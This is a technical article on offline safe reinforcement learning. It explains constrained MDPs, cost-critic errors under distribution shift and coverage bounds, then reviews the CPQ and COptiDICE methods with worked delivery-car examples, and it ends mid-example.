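# Constraint violations by offline safe reinforcement learning under distribution shift

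## Cost limits, logged data and three kinds of shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the program receives a number called the reward. The rule for choosing an action in each state is called the policy, and training adjusts it to make the total reward as large as possible. This usually takes a very large number of trials, many of which go badly. A bad trial in a simulator wastes some computing time, but one on a public road or in a hospital can injure people.

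In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the method as learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions, so that the policy first acts in the real environment after training has ended. The records might be the treatment histories of past patients or the driving logs of a fleet of cars. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a cost to each step, alongside the reward, and sets a limit on the total cost. Staying within this limit is hard to guarantee because the guarantee must be made before the policy has acted, and the policy may then meet situations that are not in the log.

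### The constrained problem

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in the late 1990s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) that is never negative, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the version that Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use, a policy π has an expected total reward R(π) and an expected total cost C(π):

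R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

and the task is

max R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l.

Here l is the cost limit, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The cost is typically 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Benchmarks usually drop the discount and add up the costs over an episode, which is one complete run. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum stays below 100 however long the episode is, even if every step is a violation, so a method that trains on discounted costs needs a rescaled limit.

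The learner has no access to P, only a log of transitions (s, a, s′, r, c), each recording a state, the action taken there, the next state, the reward and the cost. The behaviour policy, which produced the log, is usually unknown and often a mixture of several policies. Some of the logged episodes may have broken the cost limit.

The inequality C(π) ≤ l is a soft constraint: it requires the cost to stay under the limit on average over episodes. If the limit is 10, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 90 in the tenth satisfies the constraint, because its average cost is 9. A hard constraint requires every step of every episode to be safe, so a single violation in the tenth episode would be enough to fail it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) expresses the hard constraint in CMDP terms as maximizing reward while keeping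 the total cost at zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit on expected cost bounds violations in aggregate but does not specifically address any individual state. A hard constraint cannot always be met, because from some states, such as when a car is already sliding towards a wall, no policy can avoid a violation.

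Researchers compare results across tasks with different limits by reporting the normalized cost, which is the measured episode cost divided by the cost limit. A value above 1 is a violation. When the limit is zero, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a small positive number to both the cost and the limit to avoid dividing by zero. The published figure is an average over many episodes, so it tests the soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. A fair number of individual episodes can exceed the limit even when the normalized cost is 0.9.

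### Why cost is harder to estimate than reward

An offline learner has to predict a policy's cost C(π) from records of policies that behaved differently, because it can't run the policy and add up the costs as it could in a simulator.

One way is to reweight the logged episodes, giving more weight to those the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show why this becomes unreliable over long episodes. The estimate is right on average, but each episode's weight is a product of one probability ratio per step. If each ratio can reach 1.01, the weight over 1,000 steps can reach about 21,000, and a few episodes may then largely determine the estimate.

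Most methods therefore learn a cost critic, a function Q_c(s, a) that predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s. Training pushes the critic towards consistency with itself from one step to the next:

Q_c(s, a) ≈ c + γ Q_c(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the new policy.

The state s′ comes from the log, but the new policy picks the action a′. If nobody tried that action in s′, the critic's training target depends on the critic's own estimate of the action's value. In online training, the policy would soon try the action and reveal any error in the estimate. As Levine and colleagues explain, offline training has no such correction, and the errors accumulate from one round of training to the next.

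Reward critics have the same problem, but the learner uses their estimates differently. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) observe in *COptiDICE* that reward estimates may only need to rank actions correctly, whereas the constraint depends on the actual value of the cost estimate. Suppose two manoeuvres are worth 60 and 50 in reward, and the critic overrates both by 20. The learner still picks the better one. But if the cost limit is 10 and the critic predicts 9 for a policy whose true cost is 11, an error of 2 makes the learner accept an unsafe policy. If the true cost is 9 and the prediction is 11, the learner rejects a safe policy and settles for one that is slower or hardly moves. Liu and colleagues saw both failures in their benchmark runs and attribute them to this sensitivity to cost errors near the limit.

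This contrast holds only for errors that actions share. If the errors differ between actions, a learner that maximizes predicted reward will pick the actions whose reward the critic overestimates most, and the ranking will be wrong too. A similar selection effect applies to costs. Risky behaviour often earns more reward, so among the policies whose predicted cost is under the limit, the ones with the highest reward will tend to be those whose cost the critic underestimates.

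Many methods make this worse by maximizing R(π) − λ(C(π) − l), where the multiplier λ sets the weight on cost. λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit l and falls while it is below. If the critic keeps estimating a cost of 9 when the true cost is 11, and the limit lies between them, λ falls towards zero and the penalty fades while the policy is in violation. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) adds that such a scheme needs good cost estimates for every intermediate policy in training, including those that the logged data barely covers.

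The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assuming the worse value wherever the data are thin. For reward, this means lowering the estimate by a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that such a penalty stops lucky outcomes in thinly recorded regions from misleading the learner, though it cannot replace information that the log lacks. For cost, pessimism means raising the estimate, and raising it too much produces a policy that hardly moves.

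### Drift, a changed setting and a changed limit

A policy can exceed its cost limit after deployment for different reasons, and the literature uses overlapping names for them. Suppose a delivery company has logged a year of trips by human drivers, all on dry roads. Each time step a car spends too close to the vehicle ahead has a cost of 1, and the limit is 10 per trip. The company trains a policy on this log and uses it to drive a car.

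**Policy drift.** Overtaking saves time, so training pushes the policy towards it, although the human drivers seldom overtook. The car now spends part of each trip squeezed between lorries at high speed, a situation that appears only a few times in the log. The roads, the traffic and the car haven't changed, so the mismatch comes from the policy alone. Lee and colleagues are referring to this kind of mismatch when they call distribution shift the central difficulty of the offline setting.

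Drift gets worse as episodes get longer. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from imitation learning, where the learner is even given the best action for every logged state. If it errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log, the best available upper bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can also collect the states it actually reaches and get labels for them, the bound grows as Hε. The extra factor of H arises because one mistake can take the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where the error rate ε no longer applies and the policy may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

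**A changed deployment setting.** The company sends the same car to a city with icy roads. The policy brakes when it always did, but the car takes longer to stop. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts such changes by the part of the interaction that changed. Ice alters the transition dynamics. Trips that begin in a crowded depot alter the distribution of starting states. Mud on the camera alters the observations, and a cheaper chip that rounds the policy's numbers alters the policy's implementation. The paper's fifth category is a change in the reward mechanism. In a CMDP, the cost function can also change, for instance if a regulator increases the distance that counts as too close.

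Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term "distributional shift" for changes in the environment, and they class the gap between a log and a learned policy as an ordinary consequence of learning. Much of the offline literature uses the term for that gap. The disagreement matters when someone describes a method as robust to distribution shift, because robustness to the gap does not imply robustness to a change in the environment. Nor does robustness to one environmental change imply robustness to another. In Wibowo and colleagues' small grid-world experiments with three standard algorithms, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component of the environment had changed. In their theoretical work, Jin and colleagues assume almost nothing about the log's coverage, but they do assume that the log comes from the same decision process that the policy will face.

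**A changed cost limit.** The company lowers the limit from 10 to 5. The roads are still dry and the car drives as before, at a cost of 8 per trip, but its normalized cost rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The company can retrain the policy or use one that takes the limit as an input and needs no retraining (a zero-shot limit change). With the second option, the new limit can also cause drift, because the log may contain very few trips with a cost of 5.

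Ordinary benchmark evaluation tests almost only drift. In DSRL, the standard benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a method trains on a log from a simulated task and then runs in that same task. Each task has three cost limits, but every method except CDT, a sequence model that takes the limit as an input, has to train from scratch for each one, so their limits don't change after training. The benchmark also has filters that delete some of the logged trajectories, such as those in a certain range of costs. This imitates a narrower log, or a limit that the log illustrates poorly, but it doesn't change the simulator. Liu and colleagues leave environmental changes to future work. Keswani and colleagues report that their method FOCAL met its limits on every DSRL task they evaluated. This is good evidence about how FOCAL handles drift in those simulators, but it doesn't show whether FOCAL would meet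 its limits if the environment changed, for example if roads became icy.

### An illustration: 3% of steps

A hypothetical example shows how little drift it takes to exceed a cost limit. An episode has 1,000 steps, each violating step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 10. The policy would incur a cost of 4 if it stayed in familiar states. But it spends 3% of its steps in unfamiliar states, and half of those steps are violations, which add 15 to the cost and put it over the limit.

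- Familiar steps: 0.97 × 4 ≈ 3.9
- Unfamiliar steps: 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 15
- Expected cost: 18.9, a normalized cost of 1.89

A cost critic could be perfectly accurate on every familiar state and still fail to predict this. If it applied the violation rate from familiar states to the unfamiliar steps, it would predict a cost of 4 and a normalized cost of 0.4. The policy reaches the limit when about 1.2% of its steps are unfamiliar, or 12 in 1,000.

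The 3% may also be concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose the policy has a tiny chance at each step of entering unfamiliar states and never returns from them. An affected episode then spends half its steps there on average, so about 6% of episodes must be affected to reach 3% of all steps. These episodes have an average cost of about 250, compared with about 4 for the rest. Someone who watched ten episodes would have a better than even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

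### What coverage guarantees

The illustration assumed a violation rate for the unfamiliar steps. In practice nobody knows that rate, and how well it can be estimated from the log depends on coverage, the degree to which the log contains the states and actions the policy will encounter.

Write d_π(s, a) for the share of its steps that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and d_D(s, a) for the corresponding share of the log. (In the discounted setting, later steps count for less in d_π.) The policy's average cost per step is the sum of d_π(s, a) c(s, a) over all pairs. Now suppose there is a number B such that the policy visits no pair more than B times as often as the log does, so that d_π(s, a) ≤ B · d_D(s, a) everywhere. Since costs are never negative, replacing each d_π by the larger B · d_D can only increase the sum:

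Σ d_π(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B · Σ d_D(s, a) c(s, a).

The policy's cost is at most B times the log's cost. This is a simple case of what Jiang and Xie call error translation under coverage. The smallest B that works is the largest ratio of d_π to d_D, known as the concentrability coefficient.

The inequality alone can rarely show that a policy meets its cost limit, because many logs include plenty of unsafe episodes. If the log averages a cost of 4 per episode and B is 2, the policy's cost is at most 8, which is within a limit of 10. If the log averages 20, even B = 1 gives a bound of 20, well above the limit.

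The same step is more useful for bounding the critic's error. Jiang and Xie show that when a critic predicts a policy's total reward, the error is at most √B / (1 − γ) times the critic's typical one-step inconsistency on the log. The argument also applies to cost, since cost is a number attached to each step, as reward is. Under their assumptions, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to √(B/n), where n is the number of logged transitions. B measures how far a policy strays from the log, so a policy with four times the B requires four times as much data for the same accuracy. The learner has to keep the predicted cost below the limit by at least the remaining error.

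If the policy visits a pair that the log never contains, the ratio there is infinite and no B exists. Two environments can agree on every logged transition even though the missing pair is harmless in one and causes a violation on every visit in the other. No algorithm can use the log to distinguish them, however large the log is. The only upper bound left is the trivial one, which assumes that every unfamiliar step is a violation. In the illustration, that bound is 3.9 + 30 = 33.9.

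Extra assumptions can narrow the gap. Jiang and Xie describe one for critics that are linear in a set of features. The log then has to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses, and the guarantee can hold even when the ratio is infinite. For the delivery car, this means assuming that the danger of following a lorry at 110 km/h can be worked out from logged trips at 80 km/h, which may well be true but cannot be checked from the log.

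Ko and colleagues give an algorithm that needs the log to cover only an optimal policy, which is far less than covering every policy that training might try. Their guarantee is for a "near-feasible" policy, which may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the log grows. The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on the ratio for an optimal policy, which is hard to obtain before finding such a policy.

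The analysis so far concerns drift. If the roads are icy, d_π must be the policy's pattern of visits on ice, which cannot be worked out from a log of dry-road driving. The critic's one-step errors are also defined relative to dry roads. Changing the cost limit leaves both sides of the inequality the same but changes the threshold for deciding whether the policy violates the constraint.

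## Constraints-penalized Q-learning: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues proposed constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ) in 2021. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first practical method for offline safe reinforcement learning. CPQ aims to satisfy the soft constraint, a limit on average cost. A cost critic is least reliable for actions that are missing from the log, so CPQ treats those actions as breaking the limit. It doesn't do the same for states that are missing from the log, a gap that matters under policy drift.

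### Why a penalty for leaving the behaviour policy fails on mixed logs

The obvious way to combine safe and offline reinforcement learning is to train one critic for reward and one for cost, and then to solve

max E[ Q_r(s, a) ] subject to E[ Q_c(s, a) ] ≤ l and D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ.

The states come from the log and the actions from the policy π. D measures how much π's action probabilities differ from those of the behaviour policy π_β, and ξ is the small difference allowed. The second constraint keeps the policy near the data, where the critics should be accurate.

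Xu and colleagues point out that the two constraints can conflict when the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. Suppose half of the delivery company's drivers tailgate and half keep their distance. A policy that stays very close to π_β has to tailgate about half the time, which may break the cost limit. If D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the policy that always keeps its distance has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from π_β, so any ξ below 0.69 rules it out. If only one driver in ten keeps a safe distance, the divergence rises to ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

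Raising ξ to 2.3 would admit the safe policy, but it would also loosen the constraint where the drivers all behaved alike. On a narrow bridge, for example, the policy could then take an action 40% of the time that the drivers took once in a thousand crossings. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) makes the same argument for problems without costs, using a wide room where logged behaviour varies a lot and a narrow one where it hardly varies. A strong penalty stops the policy from taking the best logged action in the wide room, while a weak one lets it take bad unlogged actions in the narrow room.

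Deleting the unsafe episodes would make the two constraints compatible, but it would also remove useful examples, because the unsafe drivers were often fast and some of what they did was harmless. Xu and colleagues want the policy to combine parts of both kinds of episode, such as the fast drivers' route choices and the careful drivers' following distance. CPQ therefore drops the divergence constraint. The policy can still choose an action that is rare in the log if the action looks familiar enough and its predicted cost is within the limit.

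### The three steps

The first step trains the cost critic by minimizing

E[ (Q_c − 𝒯^π Q_c)² ] − α E[ Q_c(s, a) ], with a drawn from ν in the second term.

𝒯^π Q_c is the usual training target, c + γ Q_c(s′, a′). The distribution ν produces OOD actions at logged states, and the second term raises their estimated cost with strength α. The squared term pulls the estimates for logged actions back towards the recorded costs, but unlogged actions have no recorded costs, so their estimates rise.

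The idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the reward estimates of actions the policy favours and raises those of logged actions. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes CPQ as an extension of CQL to cost. Xu and colleagues couldn't just reverse the signs, because raising the cost estimates of every action the policy proposes would also penalize familiar, safe ones. CPQ therefore has to identify the unfamiliar actions first.

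It does this with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a pair of neural networks that train on the log beforehand. The encoder turns an action and its state into a probability distribution q(z | s, a) over short codes z. The decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a code. Training penalizes the encoder when its codes stray from a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), so actions that are typical of the log should get codes close to it. CPQ flags an action as OOD if

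KL( q(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ≥ d.

In each training round, the program takes a batch of logged states, samples ten actions per state from the current policy and raises the average Q_c of the actions it flags as unfamiliar. If it flags none, the cost critic trains as usual.

The threshold d sets how cautious the method is. In the workshop version of the paper, Xu and colleagues tried setting it at the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of the logged actions' KL values, and the 75th worked best. At that setting, a quarter of the logged actions would count as unfamiliar. The detector can also miss unfamiliar actions, because the encoder never trains on unlogged actions and may well give them codes similar to those of logged ones. Xu and colleagues leave better detectors to future work.

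The weight α adjusts automatically during training and stops rising once the average Q_c of the flagged actions is above a target l_c. Xu and colleagues use l_c = 1.5 × l in all their tasks, so a limit l of 10 gives a target of 15. Because the target applies to the average, a flagged action can still fall below the limit, as when two actions with Q_c values of 24 and 6 average 15.

The second step trains the reward critic. Xu and colleagues first tried the multiplier scheme from the previous section, which subtracts λQ_c from the reward, but it did not work well with the raised costs. A value of 15 is an artificial number, and some of the increase spills over to actions near the edge of the logged ones. CPQ therefore uses the cost critic only for a yes-or-no test:

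𝒯_P Q_r(s, a) = r + γ E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l) · Q_r(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π.

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every next action fails the test, the current action is worth only its immediate reward. CPQ also trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, a common guard against overestimation. It trains only one cost critic, because taking the lower of two cost estimates would make the policy look safer than it is.

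In the third step, the policy maximizes the reward estimate after the same test:

max E[ 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ l) · Q_r(s, a) ], with s from the log and a from π.

A failing action scores 0 whether its predicted cost is 11 or 200, so in a logged state where every action fails, the update does not favor the least dangerous one. FISOR, a later method by Zheng and colleagues, has a separate objective for states from which no policy can avoid a violation.

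CPQ runs the test only during training. A deployed CPQ policy is an ordinary network that maps a state to an action, and CPQ does not check that action before the car carries it out. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which certifies a policy's proposed actions at deployment. Adding CPQ's test at run time would help only where the cost critic is roughly accurate.

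### A worked example with a limit of 10

The figures below are hypothetical. The delivery company trains CPQ on its log of dry-road trips with l = 10.

| Situation | True future cost | Critic's estimate | Is Q_c ≤ 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged state, logged action: follow a lorry at the usual distance | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Logged state, unlogged action: overtake the lorry on a bend | 12 | 7, then 15 after step 1 | No |
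| State absent from the log: at high speed between two lorries, hold speed | 30 | 4 | Yes |

Overtaking is the case CPQ handles well. Without the first step, the estimate of 7 would pass, and if overtaking had an estimated reward of 80 and following one of 50, the policy would learn to overtake. Once the first step raises the estimate to 15, the 80 counts as 0 and the policy learns to follow instead.

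The first step cannot correct the estimate of 4 in the same way, because it only raises costs at logged states. The critic is a neural network that returns a number for any input, and here the number is low because most measurements, such as speed and lane position, resemble those of an uneventful motorway trip. If the company installed the test in the car, holding speed would pass it. The CVAE might flag the action, but its encoder was also trained only on logged states, so its output here is an extrapolation too.

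The car can get into this position even though CPQ is supposed to keep it away from unfamiliar actions. The second lorry may have pulled out behind it, for example. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways in which a policy reaches unlogged states, and CPQ addresses only the first. First, the policy may take an unfamiliar action that training failed to suppress. Second, the environment may be random, so that a familiar action in a familiar state has an unfamiliar result, or an episode may start somewhere new. Third, an outside disturbance, such as wind or a person getting in the way, may push the system off course.

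Once the policy reaches a state that no training step covered, its behaviour is whatever the network happens to output. Mao and colleagues compared the states that trained policies visited with the states in a log of a simulated running robot. CQL, the method that CPQ adapts, tended to reach unlogged states of extremely low value. The task has no safety cost, so this is evidence of drift but not direct evidence of violations. It suggests that suppressing unfamiliar actions isn't enough to keep a policy in familiar states. Mao and colleagues' method adds noise to logged states and trains the policy to return from these noisy states to good logged ones.

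### What the theorems cover

Xu and colleagues support CPQ with two theorems, both about states in the log only. They write that "we do not care about out-of-distribution states", because the states used in training come from the log. A deployed policy, however, can reach states outside it.

Theorem 1 concerns the first step. It treats the critic as a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives the update

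new Q_c(s, a) = 𝒯^π Q_c(s, a) + (α/2) · ν(a | s) / π_β(a | s).

Each round therefore adds a term to the ordinary target, and this term is large for actions that ν produces often and the log contains rarely. Xu and colleagues define an action as OOD if π_β(a | s) / ν(a | s) ≤ ε for some small ε, so the added term for such an action is at least α/(2ε). True costs are never negative, so α = 2εl is enough to raise the estimated cost of every OOD action to at least the limit l. With ε = 0.1 and l = 10, that means α = 2. The published proof is longer and wrongly states that the matrix I − γP^π, where P^π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, has no negative entries, but its conclusion still holds.

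The surcharge also spreads to earlier actions, because an action's estimated cost includes the surcharges on all the flagged actions that the policy would take afterwards. Suppose the current policy follows a lorry now and would overtake on the bend at the next step, and the critic's cost estimate for overtaking is 15. With γ = 0.995, the value Xu and colleagues used, the target for following the lorry is about 14.9 plus any immediate cost. Following the lorry fails the test because of the surcharge on overtaking, even though it is a familiar action. The effect fades if the policy stops choosing the flagged action. Until then, the method does not achieve its stated aim of leaving the costs of familiar actions unchanged.

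Theorem 2 covers both safety and reward. According to the safety part, after enough training, V̂_c(s) ≤ l at every logged state, where V̂_c(s) is the average of the estimated Q_c over the policy's actions. This is stricter in one respect than the task's soft constraint, which limits only the average cost from the starting states. But V̂_c is an estimate, so the true cost can exceed the limit even when the theorem's condition holds. The proof also assumes that every logged state has at least one action that passes the test. In a state with no such action, the policy update cannot bring the estimate under the limit.

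The surcharges in Theorem 1 are never negative, so the estimated cost should be at least as high as the true cost, and a bound on the estimate would then bound the true cost too. This argument works for a table-based critic that has the correct transition probabilities and a valid entry for every state the policy can reach, including states outside the log. But a neural network trained on a finite log can underestimate costs despite the surcharge. Theorem 2 does not account for that error, because its error term, δ, measures inaccuracy in the reward critic.

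The reward half compares the estimated reward V̂_r with V_r*, the value of the best safe policy that the log could support:

|V_r* − V̂_r| ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)³ · ( √((1 − γ)/γ) + √ε/g ) · √δ.

Here g is the lowest frequency with which the behaviour policy visits any state that the learned policy visits. The proof assumes that g is above zero, which means the learned policy visits only states that the behaviour policy also visits. This is a coverage assumption like those in the previous section, and it excludes the case of the two lorries. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a related constant may be infinite if a single deterministic policy produced the log.

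The bound is very loose even with ideal coverage. At γ = 0.995, with the term containing g set to zero, the right-hand side is about 2.3 million times √δ. The bound may help identify which quantities matter, but I don't expect it to give a meaningful performance figure.

Both the reward backup and the policy update also depend on 0 being a bad score. Xu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, so 0 is the worst possible value and using it for unsafe actions is pessimistic. Suppose the company instead gives a reward of −1 for every second on the road. A careful trip might then be worth −300, while an action that fails the cost test gets 0, a much higher score. The company could add a constant to make every reward positive, but if episodes vary in length, the constant also rewards the policy for making them longer.

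### The 2021 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The cost at each step was the torque the policy applied to the joints, which they said they limited to make the motors last longer. Costs were discounted, so at γ = 0.995 a cost incurred 500 steps into an episode counted about 8% as much as the same cost at the first step.

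For each robot they collected 2 million samples. Half came from a safe policy with low reward, which they had trained online to a limit of l = 30, and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. They trained each method for 500,000 steps and regularly ran the policy for 10 evaluation episodes. The comparison included four other methods:

- BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian combine existing offline methods, which hold the policy near the log, with a multiplier on cost.
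- CBPL (constrained batch policy learning) estimates reward and cost from the log in a game-theoretic scheme. Its designers made it for discrete actions, and Xu and colleagues extended it to continuous ones.
- BC-Safe imitates the safe half of the log.

CPQ earned more reward than the two Lagrangian methods while staying within the cost limit. BEAR-Lagrangian used one multiplier for cost and another for divergence from the logged data. The multipliers rose alternately and outweighed the reward, the conflict between constraints that motivated CPQ. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its learning curves zigzagged for a similar reason. CBPL diverged on all three robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to large estimation errors for OOD actions. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which they attribute to the detector sometimes flagging familiar actions by mistake and raising their costs.

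These results are good evidence that CPQ can learn from a mixed log, but they are an easy test of safety under drift. The torque cost depends only on the action, so a state missing from the log cannot contain a hidden hazard, as a gap between two lorries can. Half of each log also came from a policy that already met the limit, and the robots and simulators were the same in training and testing. On the later DSRL benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that CPQ far exceeded the limit on some tasks and was overcautious on others.

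Xu and colleagues also varied the limit and found that CPQ handled the different values. They conclude that a user can "adjust l post-hoc", meaning after data collection. The limit appears in the cost target l_c, the reward backup and the policy update, so changing it requires retraining, but the user can keep the same log and CVAE. This is an advantage over online learning, which would need fresh trials, and over BC-Safe, which is tied to the limit that its demonstrations obeyed. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report changing the limit zero-shot, without retraining, in a sequence model that also uses reward and cost critics.

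Retraining doesn't add data either. If the company lowers its limit from 10 to 5, the logged action with a cost of 6 fails the test. CPQ then needs logged actions with a lower cost, and where the log has none, every action scores 0.

### Later criticism of the raised costs

Zheng and colleagues, whose corresponding authors include CPQ's co-author Xianyuan Zhan, later wrote that assigning high costs to OOD and unsafe actions distorts the value function and may lead to poor generalization. Xu and colleagues had already called their cost critic "distorted" and designed the yes-or-no test with this problem in mind. The test makes the exact size of a raised cost irrelevant, but it doesn't help if the distortion moves a familiar action across the limit. This can happen because raised costs spread backward to earlier actions, and because a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs,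 so raising the estimate for one action tends to raise it for similar ones.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* and say their experiments support it. Their method also uses a CVAE, but to generate actions, so the policy chooses among actions that resemble safe logged ones. It meets the limit on many tasks where CPQ doesn't. But the two methods also differ in how they train their critics and derive the policy from them, and the benchmark scores for CPQ are those Liu and colleagues reported. The comparison therefore shows that the newer method does better overall, but not how much of CPQ's poorer performance comes from the raised costs.

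One response is to avoid using the critic to evaluate unlogged actions. *V-OCBF* (2025) argues that evaluating them can distort learning because no recorded transition supports the estimate, and it trains its safety function only on logged actions. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) goes further and scores safety from states alone. On a hopper task, a version whose score also depended on the action exceeded the cost budget in two of three training runs, while the state-only version stayed within it on average over five runs. The paper calls this difference suggestive, given how much results on that task vary between runs.

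The opposite response is to keep raising the cost estimates but control by how much. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost critic so that its average estimate for unsafe and OOD state–action pairs is at least a set threshold, and also lowers the reward estimates. Unlike CPQ, it goes back to using a multiplier on cost when it updates the policy, so the size of the raised estimates again affects the update.

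## COptiDICE: bounding the cost estimate from above

COptiDICE, which Lee and colleagues developed at about the same time as CPQ, raises the estimated cost of the policy as a whole rather than of individual actions that look unfamiliar. It calculates how high the estimate could go if the log were a somewhat unlucky sample, and keeps this upper bound within the limit. This accounts for sampling error but not for states missing from the log, so policy drift can still lead to violations.

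### Optimizing over visits

COptiDICE searches for a stationary distribution d(s, a), whereas most methods search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The distribution gives the share of steps spent taking action a in state s, written d_π(s, a) in the first section. Searching for d helps because average reward and average cost per step are weighted sums of d, so doubling a state-action pair's share doubles its contribution to both. The cost limit also becomes a limit per step, written ĉ. Without discounting, a limit of 10 over 1,000 steps corresponds to ĉ = 0.01.

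The optimization problem is

max Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) − α D_f(d ‖ d_D)

subject to

- Σ d(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ ĉ
- Σ d(s′, a′) over all a′ = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), for every state s′
- d(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Without the D_f term, this is the standard linear programme for a CMDP. The second line is the Bellman flow constraint, which makes the time spent in a state match the rate of arrival there, whether from the start of an episode or from another state. This rules out a plan in which the delivery car is always on the open motorway but never on the slip road that leads to it.

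D_f is an f-divergence, a penalty for departing from the log. It averages f(d / d_D) over the logged steps, where f is a convex function that equals 0 at 1. Lee and colleagues used f(x) = ½(x − 1)² for small problems. With this choice, a state–action pair that is as frequent under the policy as in the log has a penalty of 0, and one that is three times as frequent has a penalty of 2. α sets the weight of the penalty.

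The problem still contains the unknown transition probabilities P. COptiDICE removes them by working with the ratio

w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_D(s, a),

the stationary distribution correction. Any average over the new policy's steps then becomes a weighted average over logged steps, and the cost estimate is E[w(s, a) C(s, a)] over the log. A logged step with w = 2 counts double, and one with w = 0 drops out. The coverage number B from the first section is the largest value of w. COptiDICE uses a single ratio for each pair, so it avoids the long products that make reweighting whole episodes unreliable.

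Lagrange multipliers enforce the constraints. One multiplier, λ, sets the price of cost, and each state has a multiplier ν(s) for its flow constraint. Together they give every logged step a score:

e = R(s, a) − λ C(s, a) + γ ν(s′) − ν(s).

ν plays the part of a value function, so the score is high when a step earns reward cheaply or leads somewhere better. For given multipliers, the best w follows from a formula. With the f above, it is

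w = max(0, 1 + e/α).

If α = 0.1, a step with a score of 0.05 gets w = 1.5, and a step with a score of −0.1 or lower gets w = 0. The remaining problem is a single convex minimization over ν and λ. An actor-critic method would have to train a policy, a critic and a multiplier together, each with its own objective.

The calculation does not use value estimates for unlogged actions, the source of the errors that CPQ tries to control. Its smaller flaw is that the formula uses the single next state logged for each transition, rather than all the states that could have followed, which biases the result unless the environment is deterministic.

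### Why the plain cost estimate is not enough

The simplest version of the method, which Lee and colleagues call naive, adjusts λ by comparing the plain estimate E[wC] with ĉ. Since risky behaviour often earns more reward, the policy that looks best according to the estimates usually has an estimated cost of ĉ. If that estimate is too low, the policy violates the limit. If errors were equally likely in both directions, about half of such policies would violate it. The true share is probably higher because of the selection effect described in the first section.

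COptiDICE replaces the plain estimate with the highest value that it could take under a different weighting p̃ of the logged samples. The new weighting has to satisfy KL(p̃ ‖ d_D) ≤ ε and its own version of the flow constraint. At ε = 0 the bound equals the plain estimate, and it rises as ε grows. The maximization reduces to

min τ log E[ exp( (w(C + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀)) / τ ) ] + τε,

where τ ≥ 0 and χ are multipliers for the KL limit and the flow constraint, and s₀ is a starting state. The exponential gives costly samples more weight. COptiDICE compares this value with ĉ when it updates λ. A more familiar way to get an upper bound would be to resample the log many times and estimate the cost on each copy, but Lee and colleagues rejected that as too expensive.

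### A worked example of the upper bound

If 10% of logged steps have a cost of 1, the others have a cost of 0, and w = 1 everywhere, the plain estimate is 0.10. This example ignores the flow constraint, which could only lower the bound.

The worst reweighting gives every costly step the same extra weight. If their share rises from 0.10 to p, the KL distance is

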